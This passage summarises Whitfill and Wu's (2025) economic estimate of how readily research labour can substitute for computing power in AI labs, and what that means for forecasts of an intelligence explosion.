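Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, need no research stock because they estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, instead of r. σ measures how easily AI companies can replace computing power for experiments with research labour. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

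Whitfill and Wu assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of workers and computing power. When wages double relative to the price of computing power, a company should use 2^σ times as much computing power per worker. They can therefore estimate σ from each year's inputs and prices. Past research affects both inputs equally, so it cancels out.

Twenty-seven yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 give conflicting estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, under two models. In the simpler model, σ is 2.58, so labour can readily replace computing power. The other model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems. Its estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

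The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing power used for training. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second result, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Their staff figures also include people who don't do research. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

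The value of σ determines what a forecaster can conclude from r. If σ is above 1, r = 1 remains the threshold for accelerating progress on fixed hardware. If σ is below 1, even a high r isn't enough, because the fixed supply of experiments limits what additional AI researchers can achieve. Progress would then accelerate indefinitely only if β were negative, meaning improvements got easier as software advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They leave estimating β and λ to future work, so their method doesn't need a starting stock, but it can't substitute for an estimate of r.
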